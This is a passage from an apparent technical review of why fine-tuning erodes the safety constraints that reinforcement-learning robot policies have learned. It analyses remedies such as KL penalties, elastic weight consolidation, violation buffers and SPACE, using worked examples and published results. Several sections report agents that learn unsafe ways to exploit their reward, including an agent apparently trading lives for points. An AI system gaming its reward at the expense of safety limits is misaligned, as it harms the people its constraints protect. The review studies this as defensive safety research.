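In the mug tasks, the arm trained for 2 million steps each on closing a faucet, pushing a button and closing a drawer, then repeated the sequence. The definition of cost stayed the same throughout. CPO was the algorithm whose cost jumped at both changes from the faucet to the button, even though its objective always included a cost limit. In the running tasks, too, every method broke the limit more often just after a change of body.

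Without a frozen policy for comparison, these jumps don't separate the shift effect from erosion. A better test would compare the end of the first button visit with the start of the second. The task is the same at both points, so any rise in the frozen policy's cost would come from the 4 million steps of training on the drawer and the faucet in between. A rise would mean that a cost term in the objective had failed to protect behaviour in situations that no longer came up in training. Coursey and colleagues' cost curves suggest such a rise. Coursey and colleagues also report that the other constrained algorithms forgot safety less drastically than CPO, although those algorithms completed far fewer tasks.

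Safe EWC avoided the jumps but completed only 14% of its tasks, compared with 85% for CPO, so its low level of constraint violation is weak evidence that it retained the constraint.

The size of the penalty may explain part of the low success rate. The team had originally set λ to 5 by dividing the largest reward by the largest cost on the running robots, where each step has a cost of 0 or 1. In the mug tasks the cost of a step can reach 90, so a fallen mug subtracts 450 from the reward at every step until the episode ends. An arm could learn from this to avoid the mug and everything behind it. But PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID, which adjust λ automatically, completed even fewer tasks, so a badly scaled multiplier cannot be the whole explanation. The mug also stands between the arm and its goal, which makes the task hard for any method that tries to limit cost.

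*Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving robots, cites the 2026 study as finding that less forgetting does not reliably preserve safety. That may be true, but PPO+EWC is poor evidence for it because that policy had no safe behaviour to preserve. The arm that Josifovski and colleagues tuned with reward and EWC is better evidence.

Zhou and colleagues also recommend comparing fixed and updated systems under stable and changing conditions. For the running robots, this would mean training a policy with CPO on the intact body, removing a leg, and then tuning one copy for reward alone and another for reward with EWC. A third, frozen copy would show how much of the change in cost came from the damage.

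### Evidence from other tasks

A policy can violate a learned constraint when conditions change, even without fine-tuning. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies with eight constrained algorithms to manage diabetes in simulated patients, then tested them on patients with different physiology. Policies that satisfied their constraints in training were less safe in the test, across diabetes types, age groups and algorithm families.

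Anisimov and colleagues started with grid-world policies that were safe on their first task. Both unconstrained tuning and tuning with EWC could lose the safe behaviour. These experiments come closer to testing erosion directly than the running-robot experiments do, though in a much simpler setting.

Weakening the constraint does not always improve performance. *SafeDojo* (2026) fine-tunes a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Its full method weights the penalty for unsafe behaviour with a multiplier that adapts during training. On one simulated task, removing the adaptive multiplier raised task success to 68% but lowered the share of runs that were both successful and safe to 46%, so 22% of runs succeeded unsafely. Replacing the constrained update with unconstrained optimisation lowered both task success, to 40%,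 and safe success, to 34%.

Reward-only tuning in a simulator can also teach behaviour that is dangerous on a real machine. In *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026), policies tuned for reward did well in simulation but much worse on real robots, because they had learned unsafe ways to exploit the reward. Another method penalised departures from the original data, but a weak penalty still gave poor results on the real robot and a strong one limited improvement. The study measured success on eight tasks but did not measure safety, so it does not show how much safety the original policy lost.

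Violations can also damage a robot while it is still learning. Daneshmand and colleagues fine-tuned policies for a four-legged robot, using four random seeds, and counted failures (falls, collisions and joint-limit violations) during training. Full fine-tuning for a trot caused an average of 14.25 failures. Adding a safety filter and a recovery policy reduced the average to 7.5, and restricting the updates to a small set of directions as well reduced it to zero. For jumping, the corresponding figures in the results table are 69, 17.5 and 2, but the second is given as 27 in the text.

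The team deliberately made the starting policy fragile, and that policy had not been trained under a cost limit. The comparison also leaves out the unadapted policy's failures. It therefore shows how to make fine-tuning safer on a fragile robot, but not how many of the failures the updates caused.

Even training on safe examples can increase violations. In *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models*, Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a general-purpose robot policy to play air hockey by imitating an expert's safe demonstrations. On the physical robot, its constraint violations grew as training went on. This was not erosion of a learned constraint, because the tuning did not maximise reward and the original policy had never learned the limits of the hockey table. Safe examples may have failed to produce a safe policy because a small error in imitation can take the robot into positions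 that no demonstration covers.

Fine-tuning improved safety in *MANIGUARD* (2026), where the training data included safety annotations. Before tuning, the vision-language-action models barely attempted most of the tasks, so many of their runs were safe only because the robot did nothing useful. Tuning raised the share of runs that completed the task safely from near zero to between 7.5% and 29.8%, depending on the model. The tuned models still broke the safety rule in 6% to 21% of their successful runs.

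## Why fine-tuning removes cost-avoiding behaviour

On the KUKA arm, EWC pulled the important weights back towards their old values, yet the arm still learned to run into its joint limits. Forgetting therefore explains only part of the erosion. Violations may also earn reward, the policy may no longer be trained in hazardous states, or violations may disappear from the data used to train a cost critic. Updates meant for the task may also disrupt avoidance, because task performance and avoidance depend on the same weights. These causes often occur together but need different remedies.

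### Violations that earn reward

At the walkway, the warehouse robot's policy computes one score (a logit) for the shortcut and one for the detour, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Only the gap z between the two scores matters:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The prior policy's shortcut rate of 1% corresponds to a gap of −4.6. If the shortcut earns Δ more reward than the detour, the expected reward per decision is a baseline plus pΔ. Its gradient with respect to the gap is:

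dJ_R/dz = p(1 − p)Δ

Cost does not appear in this expression. Whenever Δ is positive, following the gradient makes the shortcut more likely, however strongly the original training discouraged it. If the shortcut were slower than the detour, Δ would be negative and reward-only tuning would make the robot safer.

To see how fast the shortcut rate rises, suppose that training changes z continuously at a rate equal to the gradient (gradient flow with unit step size). Each small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so p grows at a rate of p²(1 − p)²Δ. With Δ = 1, growth is over 600 times faster at a shortcut rate of 50% than at 1%. Integrating gives the time needed to reach any rate p:

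t = F(p) − F(0.01), where F(p) = 2 ln[p/(1 − p)] + 1/(1 − p) − 1/p

| Training time | Shortcut rate | Average cost on worn wheels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.06 |
| 51 | 2% | 0.07 |
| 84 | 5.3% | 0.10 (the limit) |
| 102 | 20% | 0.24 |
| 108 | 50% | 0.53 |

A short trial run can look safe when a longer one would not be. After 51 time units, the robot would still be well within its limit, and a team would need about 2,300 decisions from each policy to detect the change in the shortcut rate. Another 33 units of the same training would bring the robot to its limit, and 24 more after that would raise the shortcut rate to 50%.

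The reciprocal of the shortcut rate, 1/p, gives an earlier warning. While p is small, 1/p falls by about 1 per time unit, from 100 at the start to 50 after 51 units. If it keeps falling at the same average rate, the robot will reach its limit, where 1/p is 19, after about 83 units.

Practical algorithms change this timing. An algorithm that learns from samples can't reinforce the shortcut for earning more reward until the policy has tried it, and at a shortcut rate of 1%, there is more than a one-in-three chance that 100 decisions include no shortcut. Natural-gradient methods scale each update by its effect on the action probabilities, which cancels the factor p(1 − p). The robot then reaches its limit after 37% of the time it takes to reach a 50% shortcut rate, instead of 78%. A stricter prior policy only delays the problem. Starting from a rate of 0.1%, plain gradient flow would reach the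 limit after about 989 units.

The robot trains on the walkway decision itself, and its behaviour changes in the direction the objective rewards, so this is not forgetting in the strict sense. A method that only preserves old behaviour can slow this change or stop it part-way, but it has to work against the reward.

*RL's Razor* reports that reinforcement learning on a policy's own data tends to find, among the policies that solve a new task, those closest to the original in KL divergence. This tendency does little to preserve a learned constraint when violating it increases reward. If solving the task means maximizing reward, every solution violates the constraint, including the one closest to the original policy.

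When this is the cause, reward and cost typically rise together in states that the robot visits often. An engineer can confirm it by restarting a simulator from the same hazardous state, forcing each available action in turn and comparing the rewards that follow. If the unsafe action leads to more reward, the objective is causing the erosion, and more reward-only training in that state will speed it up.

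### Hazardous states that drop out of practice

Avoidance can also decay where violations earn no reward, because updating a neural network for one state can change the policy's behaviour in others. Training does not correct these changes in states that the robot no longer visits. A policy stored as a table, with a separate entry for each state, would keep its old behaviour in those states.

Wołczyk and colleagues divide a task into close states, which the agent visits as soon as fine-tuning starts, and far states, which it can reach only through the close ones. In a state coverage gap, the prior policy performs well in the far states but has not learned the close ones. In an imperfect cloning gap, the prior policy is a slightly inaccurate copy of a good one. It performs reasonably well in all states, but its small errors add up, so the agent seldom reaches the far states. In both cases,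 the agent spends early fine-tuning almost entirely in the close states, while its behaviour in the far states deteriorates.

Their example of an imperfect cloning gap is NetHack, a video game set in a dungeon with many levels. The prior policy had learned by imitating a rule-based program but rarely left the first level. The team compared plain fine-tuning with EWC and with two methods that penalise KL divergence from the prior policy. Behavioural cloning applies the penalty in stored states, while kickstarting applies it in the states the current policy visits.

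| Method | Average NetHack score |
|---|---|
| Prior policy, no fine-tuning | 5,218 |
| Training from scratch | 776 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 647 |
| Fine-tuning with EWC | 3,976 |
| Fine-tuning with behavioural cloning | 7,610 |
| Fine-tuning with kickstarting | 10,588 |

Plain fine-tuning destroyed so much of the prior policy's skill that the resulting policy scored lower than one trained from scratch. Part of the gap may instead come from the entropy bonus, a reward for acting more randomly, which the team switched off when using the methods for preserving skills.

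Kickstarting had the best overall score but was poor at preserving the agent's ability to solve a box-pushing puzzle deeper in the dungeon. Its penalty for departing from the pretrained policy applies only in states the agent visits, and the agent did not reach the puzzle early in fine-tuning. Behavioural cloning kept training the agent on the puzzle using stored games.

In one experiment on Montezuma's Revenge, a game of connected rooms, a policy was pre-trained only from Room 7 onwards and then fine-tuned from the first room, which created a state coverage gap. With plain fine-tuning, the agent took about 20 million steps to reach Room 7, and its success rate in that room fell considerably in the meantime. The rate began to recover once the agent arrived but did not return to its original level. Behavioural cloning and EWC kept the rate stable. Kickstarting failed completely because it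 also made the agent imitate the pre-trained policy in the early rooms, where that policy had never been trained.

A simulated robot arm lost its skills even faster. Before fine-tuning, its policy could perform the last two of four tasks in a sequence. After 100,000 steps, its success rate on the final task had fallen to zero, although it still gave a high probability to some of the correct actions. When the familiar tasks came first, the arm forgot nothing, and plain fine-tuning matched or slightly outperformed the methods for preserving skills. Losses therefore depend on what the policy trains on early in fine-tuning, as well as on how much its weights change.

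Hazardous states are often far states for a constrained policy because it learned to avoid them. These experiments measured skills, so applying their results to constraints is an extrapolation, but a lost constraint is probably harder to relearn than a lost skill. The agent in Montezuma's Revenge partly relearned Room 7 because success there still earned reward. Under reward-only tuning, a robot that returns to a hazardous state gets no signal to relearn avoidance unless violations also happen to reduce its reward.

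More recent experiments show that practice can also become uneven when the task stays fixed. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, trained language models on unchanging sets of logic, mathematics and programming problems. For each problem, a model wrote several answers and learned from the differences in their scores. It therefore learned nothing from a problem when its answers were all right or all wrong, and the set of problems it could learn from shifted as the model changed.

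To isolate the effect of this changing selection, the team saved the successful answers from such runs and trained two fresh copies of the model to imitate them, one in the original order and the other in random order. In all six comparisons, the copy trained in the original order lost more of the performance it had gained during training. In one programming comparison, it ended 12.4 percentage points below its earlier best results, compared with 4.3 for the copy trained in random order. Forgetting also persisted when the training data kept the problems that the model always solved, so their disappearance was not the only reason for it.

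Mixing old successful answers into reinforcement learning reduced forgetting in seven of eight settings. In the eighth, ordinary training had stopped improving early, so there was little to forget. A KL penalty was less reliable, partly because it limits movement away from the starting model and does not protect anything learned since.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting in language models than training on supplied answers, and attributes this to learning from the model's own current outputs. This is compatible with the earlier finding, though it seems to conflict with it. Learning from its own behaviour can keep a policy closer to where it started, but it also means that the policy's current behaviour determines what it practises.

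To check whether a policy is losing its constraints through lack of practice, an engineer can test it on a fixed set of hazardous states and count how often training visits similar ones. If unsafe actions become more probable in rarely visited states where violations earn no extra reward, lack of practice is a likely cause, even if measured cost stays flat.

### Violations that vanish from the training data

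Fine-tuning can remove cost-avoiding behaviour even when cost stays in the objective, because the algorithm still has to learn which actions are costly. Many algorithms learn this from a replay buffer, a store of recent experience. As the policy improves, violations become rarer, and new experience eventually replaces the old examples of violations in the buffer.

In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) demonstrated the problem with a simple game. A player on a hill moves left or right and earns more reward higher up, but falls off by going too far in either direction. The best strategy is to turn back before the edge. A deep Q-network, which estimates the future reward of each action, quickly learned to avoid falling. With further training, it settled on always moving right, and the player went over the edge.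 This forgetting occurred even though the objective still discouraged falling, which ended the game and so reduced future reward.

Their remedy was a second network that predicts whether a catastrophe is near. They trained it on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states, and the algorithm subtracted its predictions from the estimated value of actions. On the hill, every agent with this addition stopped falling within 14 runs. Showing the original network more catastrophes did not help. The team concluded that an agent also needs to recognise the states that lead up to a catastrophe. In a task where a cart balances a pole, a warning five steps ahead came too late to correct the movement, so the team extended the warning to 20 steps.

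The remedy also failed to reduce accidents in Seaquest, an underwater shooting game, although it raised the score. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have been trading lives for points. An agent that remembers a hazard can still violate a constraint if doing so earns more than the penalty takes away.

*Hazard Compression* reports a similar problem in generative replay, in which a diffusion model learns from past experience and generates artificial experience for further training. A cost penalty suppressed violations, so they disappeared from the replay buffer. Periodic retraining on what remained lowered the diffusion model's hazard fidelity, its score for reproducing hazardous experience, from 13.3% to 0.6%. A separate buffer that preserved rare violations raised the score to 8.6% and reduced violations by 99.8% in a running task with a speed limit.

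Hazard fidelity is expected to fall somewhat as a policy becomes safer, because there are fewer hazards to reproduce. The reduction in violations is stronger evidence that the missing examples mattered. On another task, hazard fidelity stayed high but the cost multiplier grew out of control, and more examples of violations would not have fixed that.

Safety critics face the same shortage of examples. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) train a critic to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot will fail within a set number of steps. They store safe and unsafe experience in separate buffers and draw a fixed proportion of every training batch from each buffer. They argue that otherwise the critic would train mostly on safe examples as the policy improved, and would forget earlier kinds of failure.

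Training on violations more often than they occur distorts estimates of risk. If 1% of situations lead to a violation but half of the training examples are violations, a critic trained without correction will tend to predict a risk of 50% where the true risk is 1%. That may be acceptable for a cautious filter, but not for an estimate of expected cost. *TAP* (2026), a method for training AI agents to avoid rare harm, corrects for this by weighting episodes. On two benchmarks, risky cases make up 40% of training episodes instead of 10%. Each risky episode gets a weight of 0.25 and each safe one a weight of 1.5, which restores the original proportions.

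A buffer of old violations may still lack the examples needed after adaptation. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a safety critic that learns from the actions of a cautious policy. If that policy never grasps a bag, the critic learns little about the danger of dragging the bag across a table, which it will have to judge once the robot starts its task. A critic that came with the prior policy could similarly have learned little about the actions of a faster, tuned policy.

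Researchers can test for this cause by holding out a labelled set of hazardous experiences from training and regularly checking the critic's predictions on it. If the predicted cost falls while the actions are still dangerous, the critic has lost what it learned about the hazard. The labels need checking under the new dynamics, because a change in the robot can make some old hazards harmless and create new ones.

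### Weights shared by the task and the constraint

Updates for other states can change the robot's behaviour even in states it still visits. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) uses the term "churn" for such changes in a network's outputs for states outside the training batch. It describes how churn in estimated values and churn in the policy can each cause more of the other.

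In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022), Schaul, Barreto and colleagues measured how often the highest-valued action changed while deep Q-networks learned Atari games. A single update changed it in about 10% of states. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a change of that size would take, the median answer was 1,000. The rate of change, or churn, remained high when they fixed the training data, but fell sharply when they replaced deep learning with a linear model. It was also lower when the best action's value exceeded the others' by more.

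These figures suggest that fine-tuning can easily replace a safe action with an unsafe one when the safe action has only a slight lead, even if the training is unrelated to that choice. They do not measure the rate of erosion, because they count only complete switches between actions, while many robot policies shift their probabilities gradually. A later update may also reverse an earlier switch.

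A small example from Wołczyk and colleagues shows how the interference works. An agent walks right to collect an apple and then left to take it home. The logit for moving right is w·o + b, where w and b are the policy's only two weights, and the observation o is −c on the way out and c on the way back. The prior policy has learned only the return journey. An update of size η that favours moving right on the way out changes w by −ηc and b by η. On the return journey, the logit for moving right therefore changes by:

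c × (−ηc) + η = η(1 − c²)

If c is less than 1, learning to walk out makes the agent more likely to go the wrong way on its return. If c equals 1, the two effects cancel, and if c is greater than 1, the update helps. In the experiments, smaller values of c did cause more forgetting. Interference therefore depends on how similar the network's inputs are in the two situations. If a robot's sensors barely distinguish an empty aisle from a walkway with people in it, training in one will strongly affect its behaviour in the other.

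Suppose the shortcut across the warehouse walkway earns no extra reward, but short routes elsewhere are faster and harmless. Training on those routes raises the logits for all short routes, including the shortcut, because they share a weight. If the logit gap at the walkway rises from −4.6 to −2.6, the shortcut rate rises from 1% to 6.9%, and the average cost on worn wheels becomes 0.12, which is over the limit.

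Shared skills can also make a robot more capable of causing harm. *HazardArena* (2026) tested vision-language-action models on pairs of tasks that require similar movements, one safe and one unsafe. Fine-tuning on the safe tasks alone also raised success on the unsafe ones. A lower success rate on unsafe tasks did not always mean safer behaviour, because in several cases the less successful model committed to the hazardous action more often but carried it out less well. The increased success on unsafe tasks reflects greater ability, not necessarily the loss of a learned constraint, but it shows that fine-tuning on harmless data can also affect what a model does in hazardous situations.

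To test for interference, an engineer can copy the policy, update the copy once using only harmless states, and compare its action probabilities with the original's in a set of hazardous states. The difference after one update may be only noise, so the test needs repeating with many batches. A consistent rise in the probability of unsafe actions indicates interference. If the rise shrinks when the engineer freezes the layers used in both harmless and hazardous states, shared weights are probably the cause.

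### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Cause | Suitable remedy | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Violations earn reward | Put cost back into the objective or block unsafe actions | Preserving old weights or adding reward-only practice |
| The policy stops visiting hazardous states | Rehearse safe actions in stored hazardous states, or start some episodes there and count the cost | A KL penalty only in the states that the policy now visits |
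| Violations vanish from the data | Keep violations, and the steps before them, in a separate buffer | A larger cost multiplier with a critic that no longer recognises the hazard |
| Updates interfere through shared weights | Penalise changes in action probabilities in hazardous states, protect important weights or make smaller updates | Checking cost only in the states used for training |

Testing whether violations increase reward should come first, because it needs only a simulator and a few forced actions. If they do, methods that reduce forgetting cannot remove the incentive to violate. If they don't, adding cost to the objective may still fail to prevent violations in states that never appear in training. Some adaptations therefore need both remedies, as the KUKA arm did.

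How well rehearsal works also depends on the algorithm. Methods such as PPO learn from the current policy's own experience, and training them on old experience can make them unstable. Behavioural cloning avoids this by adding a separate penalty in stored states. In Wołczyk and colleagues' arm experiments, as few as 100 stored examples were enough to preserve good performance, although performance on the familiar tasks dropped more at the start.

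Examples of violations are easiest to collect during the original constrained training, while the policy still makes mistakes. Once it has learned to avoid violations, new examples have to come from a simulator or from accidents. The team that trains the prior policy should therefore save the examples and hand them over with the policy.

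## Penalising departure from the prior policy

One way to protect a learned constraint is to keep the new policy close to the old one. The engineer freezes a copy of the prior policy and adds a penalty that grows as the tuned policy moves away from it. This requires neither a definition of an unwanted event nor a sensor to detect one, so it can be used on physical robots that lack such sensors. The penalty can measure change in the policy's behaviour, as a KL penalty does, or in its network weights, as elastic weight consolidation (EWC) does.

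### The KL penalty

With a KL penalty, the objective of fine-tuning becomes:

maximise J_R(π) − β · E[ KL(π ‖ π₀) ]

At each update, the algorithm runs the tuned and frozen networks on the same batch of states. It computes the KL divergence between their action probabilities in each state, averages the results and multiplies the average by the KL weight β. A large β heavily penalises even a small change in behaviour, while setting β to 0 tunes the network on reward alone.

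The penalty can average the departure from the prior policy over the states that the current policy visits, as in the kickstarting method that Wołczyk and colleagues tested, or over stored states, as in behavioural cloning. Only stored states protect a robot's learned response to hazards it no longer meets.

Stored states also let the engineer give hazards extra weight. If the walkway decision makes up 1% of the states visited in training but 20% of the stored ones, the penalty there is 20 times as strong, relative to reward, as it would be if computed on visited states with the same β.

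### How strong the penalty must be

For a single decision, one can calculate the effect of β exactly. The best policy maximises:

Σ π(a) r(a) − β Σ π(a) log[ π(a) / π₀(a) ]

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another gains nothing. This means that r(a) − β log[π(a)/π₀(a)] must have the same value for every action. Solving for π(a) gives:

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp( r(a)/β )

The penalised policy is therefore the prior policy with each action's probability scaled up according to its reward, then normalised to sum to 1. For the warehouse robot, whose shortcut earns 1 more than the detour, the odds of taking the shortcut are:

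p/(1 − p) = (0.01/0.99) · exp(1/β)

The shortcut rate rises from 1% to 60% with β = 0.2, to 6.9% with β = 0.5, and to 2.7% with β = 1. On worn wheels, the cost limit of 0.10 allows a shortcut rate of at most 5.3%, or 5.5 times the prior odds. Meeting the limit therefore requires a β of at least 1/ln 5.5, or about 0.59.

This threshold is proportional to the shortcut's advantage in reward. If the designer doubles all rewards, β must double too, so a value copied from another project is meaningless unless the rewards have the same scale. In a task with many steps, the advantage includes all the later reward that an action leads to, minus later penalties, so it can be much larger than the difference in immediate reward.

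A stricter prior policy helps more with the penalty than under reward-only tuning, where it only delays the violation. Starting from a shortcut rate of 0.1% lowers the required β from 0.59 to 0.25, and the protection lasts as long as the penalty is applied.

Many implementations use the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π₀ ‖ π), including both of Wołczyk and colleagues' methods. For the warehouse robot, the best shortcut rate then satisfies β(p − 0.01) = p(1 − p), which gives very different results:

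| β | Shortcut rate with KL(π ‖ π₀) | Average cost | Shortcut rate with KL(π₀ ‖ π) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.62 | 80% | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 6.9% | 0.12 | 51% | 0.53 |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.08 | 10% | 0.15 |
| Smallest β that keeps the limit | 0.59 | 0.10 | 1.17 | 0.10 |

KL(π₀ ‖ π) weights each action by how often the prior policy took it. When a rare action becomes common, that action contributes little to the penalty, and most of the penalty comes from the usual action becoming less frequent. KL(π ‖ π₀) weights each action by how often the new policy takes it, so it penalises newly common actions more heavily. Learned constraints often erode through such actions, so KL(π ‖ π₀) is the better choice for preserving them if the algorithm allows it.

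### Elastic weight consolidation

EWC adds a penalty on the weights to the training loss:

loss + (κ/2) · Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

Here θᵢ is a weight's current value, θᵢ⁰ is its value in the prior policy, and Fᵢ is its estimated importance. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced the method in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They compared the penalty to a spring that anchors each weight to its old value, with stiffer springs on more important weights. When they penalised changes to all weights equally, their network kept more of its old task but could not learn the new one properly.

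To estimate importance, the engineer runs the prior policy before fine-tuning and records states and actions. For each recorded step, one calculates how sensitive the logarithm of the action's probability is to each weight, squares the result and averages over the steps:

Fᵢ = average of [ ∂ log π₀(a|s) / ∂θᵢ ]²

Josifovski and colleagues calculated Fᵢ from runs in the randomised simulator, and Coursey and colleagues used the final 20 episodes on each task. Once Fᵢ has been calculated, EWC needs no old data. Its penalty applies throughout fine-tuning, wherever the robot goes, but it protects only behaviour reflected in the recorded steps. A constrained policy seldom enters hazardous states, so these states may contribute almost nothing to Fᵢ. Adding stored hazard states to the sample before calculating Fᵢ should help.

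EWC can also give little protection to a choice that the prior policy made with near certainty, if the policy chooses from a list of actions. Suppose the gap z between the warehouse robot's two logits is its only weight. The importance of z is then p₀(1 − p₀), or 0.0099. If the prior policy had taken the shortcut 0.1% of the time instead of 1%, the importance would be about 0.001 and the penalty for the same change in z would be ten times smaller, although z would also have to change more to reach the limit. For a policy that draws joint speeds from a bell curve, greater certainty means a narrower curve and a higher importance.

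The same example has a tipping point. The pull of the reward on z is p(1 − p), which grows as the shortcut becomes more common, while the stiffness of the spring stays fixed. If training follows the gradient from the prior policy, κ = 2.7 stops the shortcut rate at 2.2%, but with κ = 2.5 the reward's pull exceeds the spring's until the rate reaches 82%. At κ = 2.7, making the shortcut 5% more rewarding would cause a similar jump. A KL penalty in the direction KL(π ‖ π₀) has no such tipping point, because its pull also contains the factor p(1 − p). A real network has many weights and may behave less abruptly, but a value of κ that works in one test could still fail after a small change in the task.

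In practice, a higher κ does not reliably improve retention. Coursey and colleagues tried values from 0.5 to 100 on the running cheetah. Every value reduced forgetting compared with no penalty, but larger values did not always reduce it further. They chose 10 because it gave the most stable performance on the intact body without slowing learning on the damaged one.

Part of the difficulty is that Fᵢ is an approximation that treats each weight separately, although a network's behaviour depends on combinations of weights. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the estimates by adding random noise to the weights of a network that played Atari games. Noise concentrated on supposedly unimportant weights did less harm than equal noise on all weights, so the estimates were informative. But noise restricted to directions that should have had no effect, according to the estimates, still lowered the score,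 which suggests that EWC treats some weights as safe to change when they are not.

Wołczyk and colleagues found that EWC performed better than plain fine-tuning in all their environments but consistently worse than the best alternative. It remains useful when old data are unavailable or computing power is limited, since the other methods process extra examples at every step.

### Averages that hide local damage

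Engineers often monitor the average KL divergence over all visited states, and some algorithms cap it. Neither reliably detects erosion. When the warehouse robot's shortcut rate rises from 1% to 60%, the divergence at the walkway is about 2.1 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). If the walkway makes up 1% of visited states and the policy is unchanged elsewhere, the average is only 0.02 nats.

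If the policy had instead changed by 0.02 nats in every state, the average would be the same, but the shortcut rate would be about 3.6% and the cost 0.08, which is within the limit. A policy with an average change of 0.02 nats can therefore either meet its constraint or exceed the limit sixfold.

This dilution is a problem when someone sets a threshold for the average divergence, so it is better to set a separate threshold for each group of hazard states. At the walkway, the cost limit corresponds to a divergence of about 0.046 nats, so an alarm set at that value would sound long before the shortcut rate reached 60%. The dilution does not affect the penalised objective itself if the objective averages reward and divergence over the same states, because the walkway's reward then also has a weight of only 1%.

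### How far cost can rise

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, proved a general bound on the difference in cost between two policies. With the dynamics held fixed, it is a bound on erosion:

J_C(π) − J_C(π₀) ≤ E[A_C]/(1 − γ) + [ 2γε/(1 − γ)² ] · √( ½ E[KL(π ‖ π₀)] )

The cost advantage A_C is the extra cost expected from taking a given action once and then following the prior policy, compared with following the prior policy throughout. E[A_C] is its average over the states the prior policy visits and the actions the new policy takes in them. The KL divergence is averaged over the same states. The number ε is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage in a single state.

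The E[A_C] term estimates the cost of the new actions in states the prior policy already visits. The KL term accounts for the new states these actions lead to. A KL penalty directly reduces only the KL term, but a policy that barely changes also can't increase E[A_C] much. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies the bound to an update that ignores cost, so it has to assume the worst possible value for E[A_C].

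For most robots, the bound is too loose to certify anything. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and an average divergence of 0.02 nats, the KL term alone allows total discounted cost to rise by 198, even though the total can never exceed 100 if each step costs at most 1. Getting the KL term below 1 would require an average divergence of about 0.0000005 nats. Achiam and colleagues acknowledge that updates small enough to satisfy the theory would be impractical, and their algorithm uses a looser limit.

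The bound is still useful because it shows that the same divergence is more dangerous when the planning horizon is longer (γ closer to 1) or when even one state has a high ε, however rare that state is. The effect of a single rare state is another reason to test hazard states separately.

A standard result called the simulation lemma gives a similar bound for the shift effect. If no step costs more than c_max, then for the same policy in old and new dynamics:

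| J_new(π₀) − J_old(π₀) | ≤ [ γ c_max/(1 − γ)² ] · D

D is the largest total variation distance, over all states and actions, between the old and new probabilities of the next state. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. For the warehouse robot's detour, worn wheels move a probability of 0.05 from a safe outcome to the walkway, so the distance is 0.05. The robot takes the detour 99% of the time and a slip has a cost of 1, so the shift effect is 0.99 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.0495, as measured earlier.

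Adding the two bounds limits the tuned policy's cost in the new dynamics:

J_new(π) ≤ J_old(π₀) + bound on the shift effect + bound on erosion

The KL weight β affects only the bound on the erosion that training causes. Even with an infinite β, the policy would still have the prior policy's cost in the new dynamics, including the shift effect from the worn wheels.

### When the prior policy is a bad anchor

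If the prior policy already exceeds its limit in the new dynamics, as the warehouse robot's does when its wheels slip on 15% of detours, penalising departure from it keeps the robot close to unsafe behaviour. Suppose the robot could always avoid slipping by driving the detour slowly, which earns 0.2 less. The prior policy chose this once in 1,000 decisions, because the robot had no reason to slow down when its wheels were good.

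A KL penalty with no cost term will make the slow detour rarer still, since it earns less. Adding a cost term can reverse this, but it has to overcome the penalty. For the slow detour to become as common as the ordinary one, the cost multiplier λ would have to be about 28 with β = 0.59, but only about 6 with β = 0.1. A strong KL penalty therefore makes the cost term less effective when the prior policy favours the wrong behaviour. Wołczyk and colleagues similarly warn that, for skills, these methods can do harm if the prior policy is poor, because they stop the policy from improving.

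An alternative is to let the permitted distance grow when the anchor gets in the way. Yang, Rosca and colleagues (2021), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies*, do this with an algorithm called SPACE. It learns from a baseline policy that may be slow, unsafe or both. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Change the current policy to increase reward, with a cap on the KL divergence from the policy before the step.
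2. If the result is too far from the baseline policy, move it to the nearest policy within a permitted distance h_D.
3. If the result exceeds the cost limit, move it to the nearest policy that satisfies the limit.

The cost correction comes last, so when the baseline and the cost limit conflict, the limit takes priority. The permitted distance starts small. It grows whenever cost has risen or reward has fallen since the previous iteration:

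new h_D = old h_D + v · (J_C − d)²

Here d is the cost limit and v is a constant. A policy far over the limit gets much more room to move away from an unsafe baseline. A policy far under the limit also gets more room if its reward falls, because it can explore with less risk of exceeding the limit. Near the limit, h_D hardly changes.

The team tested SPACE on five simulated tasks, including traffic control and a racing game in which the baseline came from a human player's driving. On average, SPACE earned 40% more reward than earlier algorithms, with a tenth of the constraint violations. It was the only algorithm to satisfy the constraint in the two traffic tasks and the racing game. In the racing game, its policy first moved closer to the human baseline, which scored poorly, and later moved away from it. The policy earned less reward when the team kept the distance h_D fixed. In a task where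 a robot had to move in a circle, adjusting the distance gave 2.3 times as much reward as keeping it fixed.

The competing methods that used CPO with a fixed or gradually fading penalty for departing from the baseline policy violated the constraint more often. But their initial penalty weight was 1 in every task, so a better-chosen weight might have narrowed the gap.

SPACE needs a cost signal throughout training, so it loses the main practical advantage of a pure closeness penalty. Its corrections rely on linear approximations, so a single update may still exceed the limit. Yang, Rosca and colleagues note that h_D may not grow enough to include the best policy, and suggest rerunning the algorithm with the learned policy as the new baseline. They trained new networks instead of continuing to train the baseline, so their results do not measure how well SPACE prevents erosion in a fine-tuned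 policy.

### Evidence from games and robots

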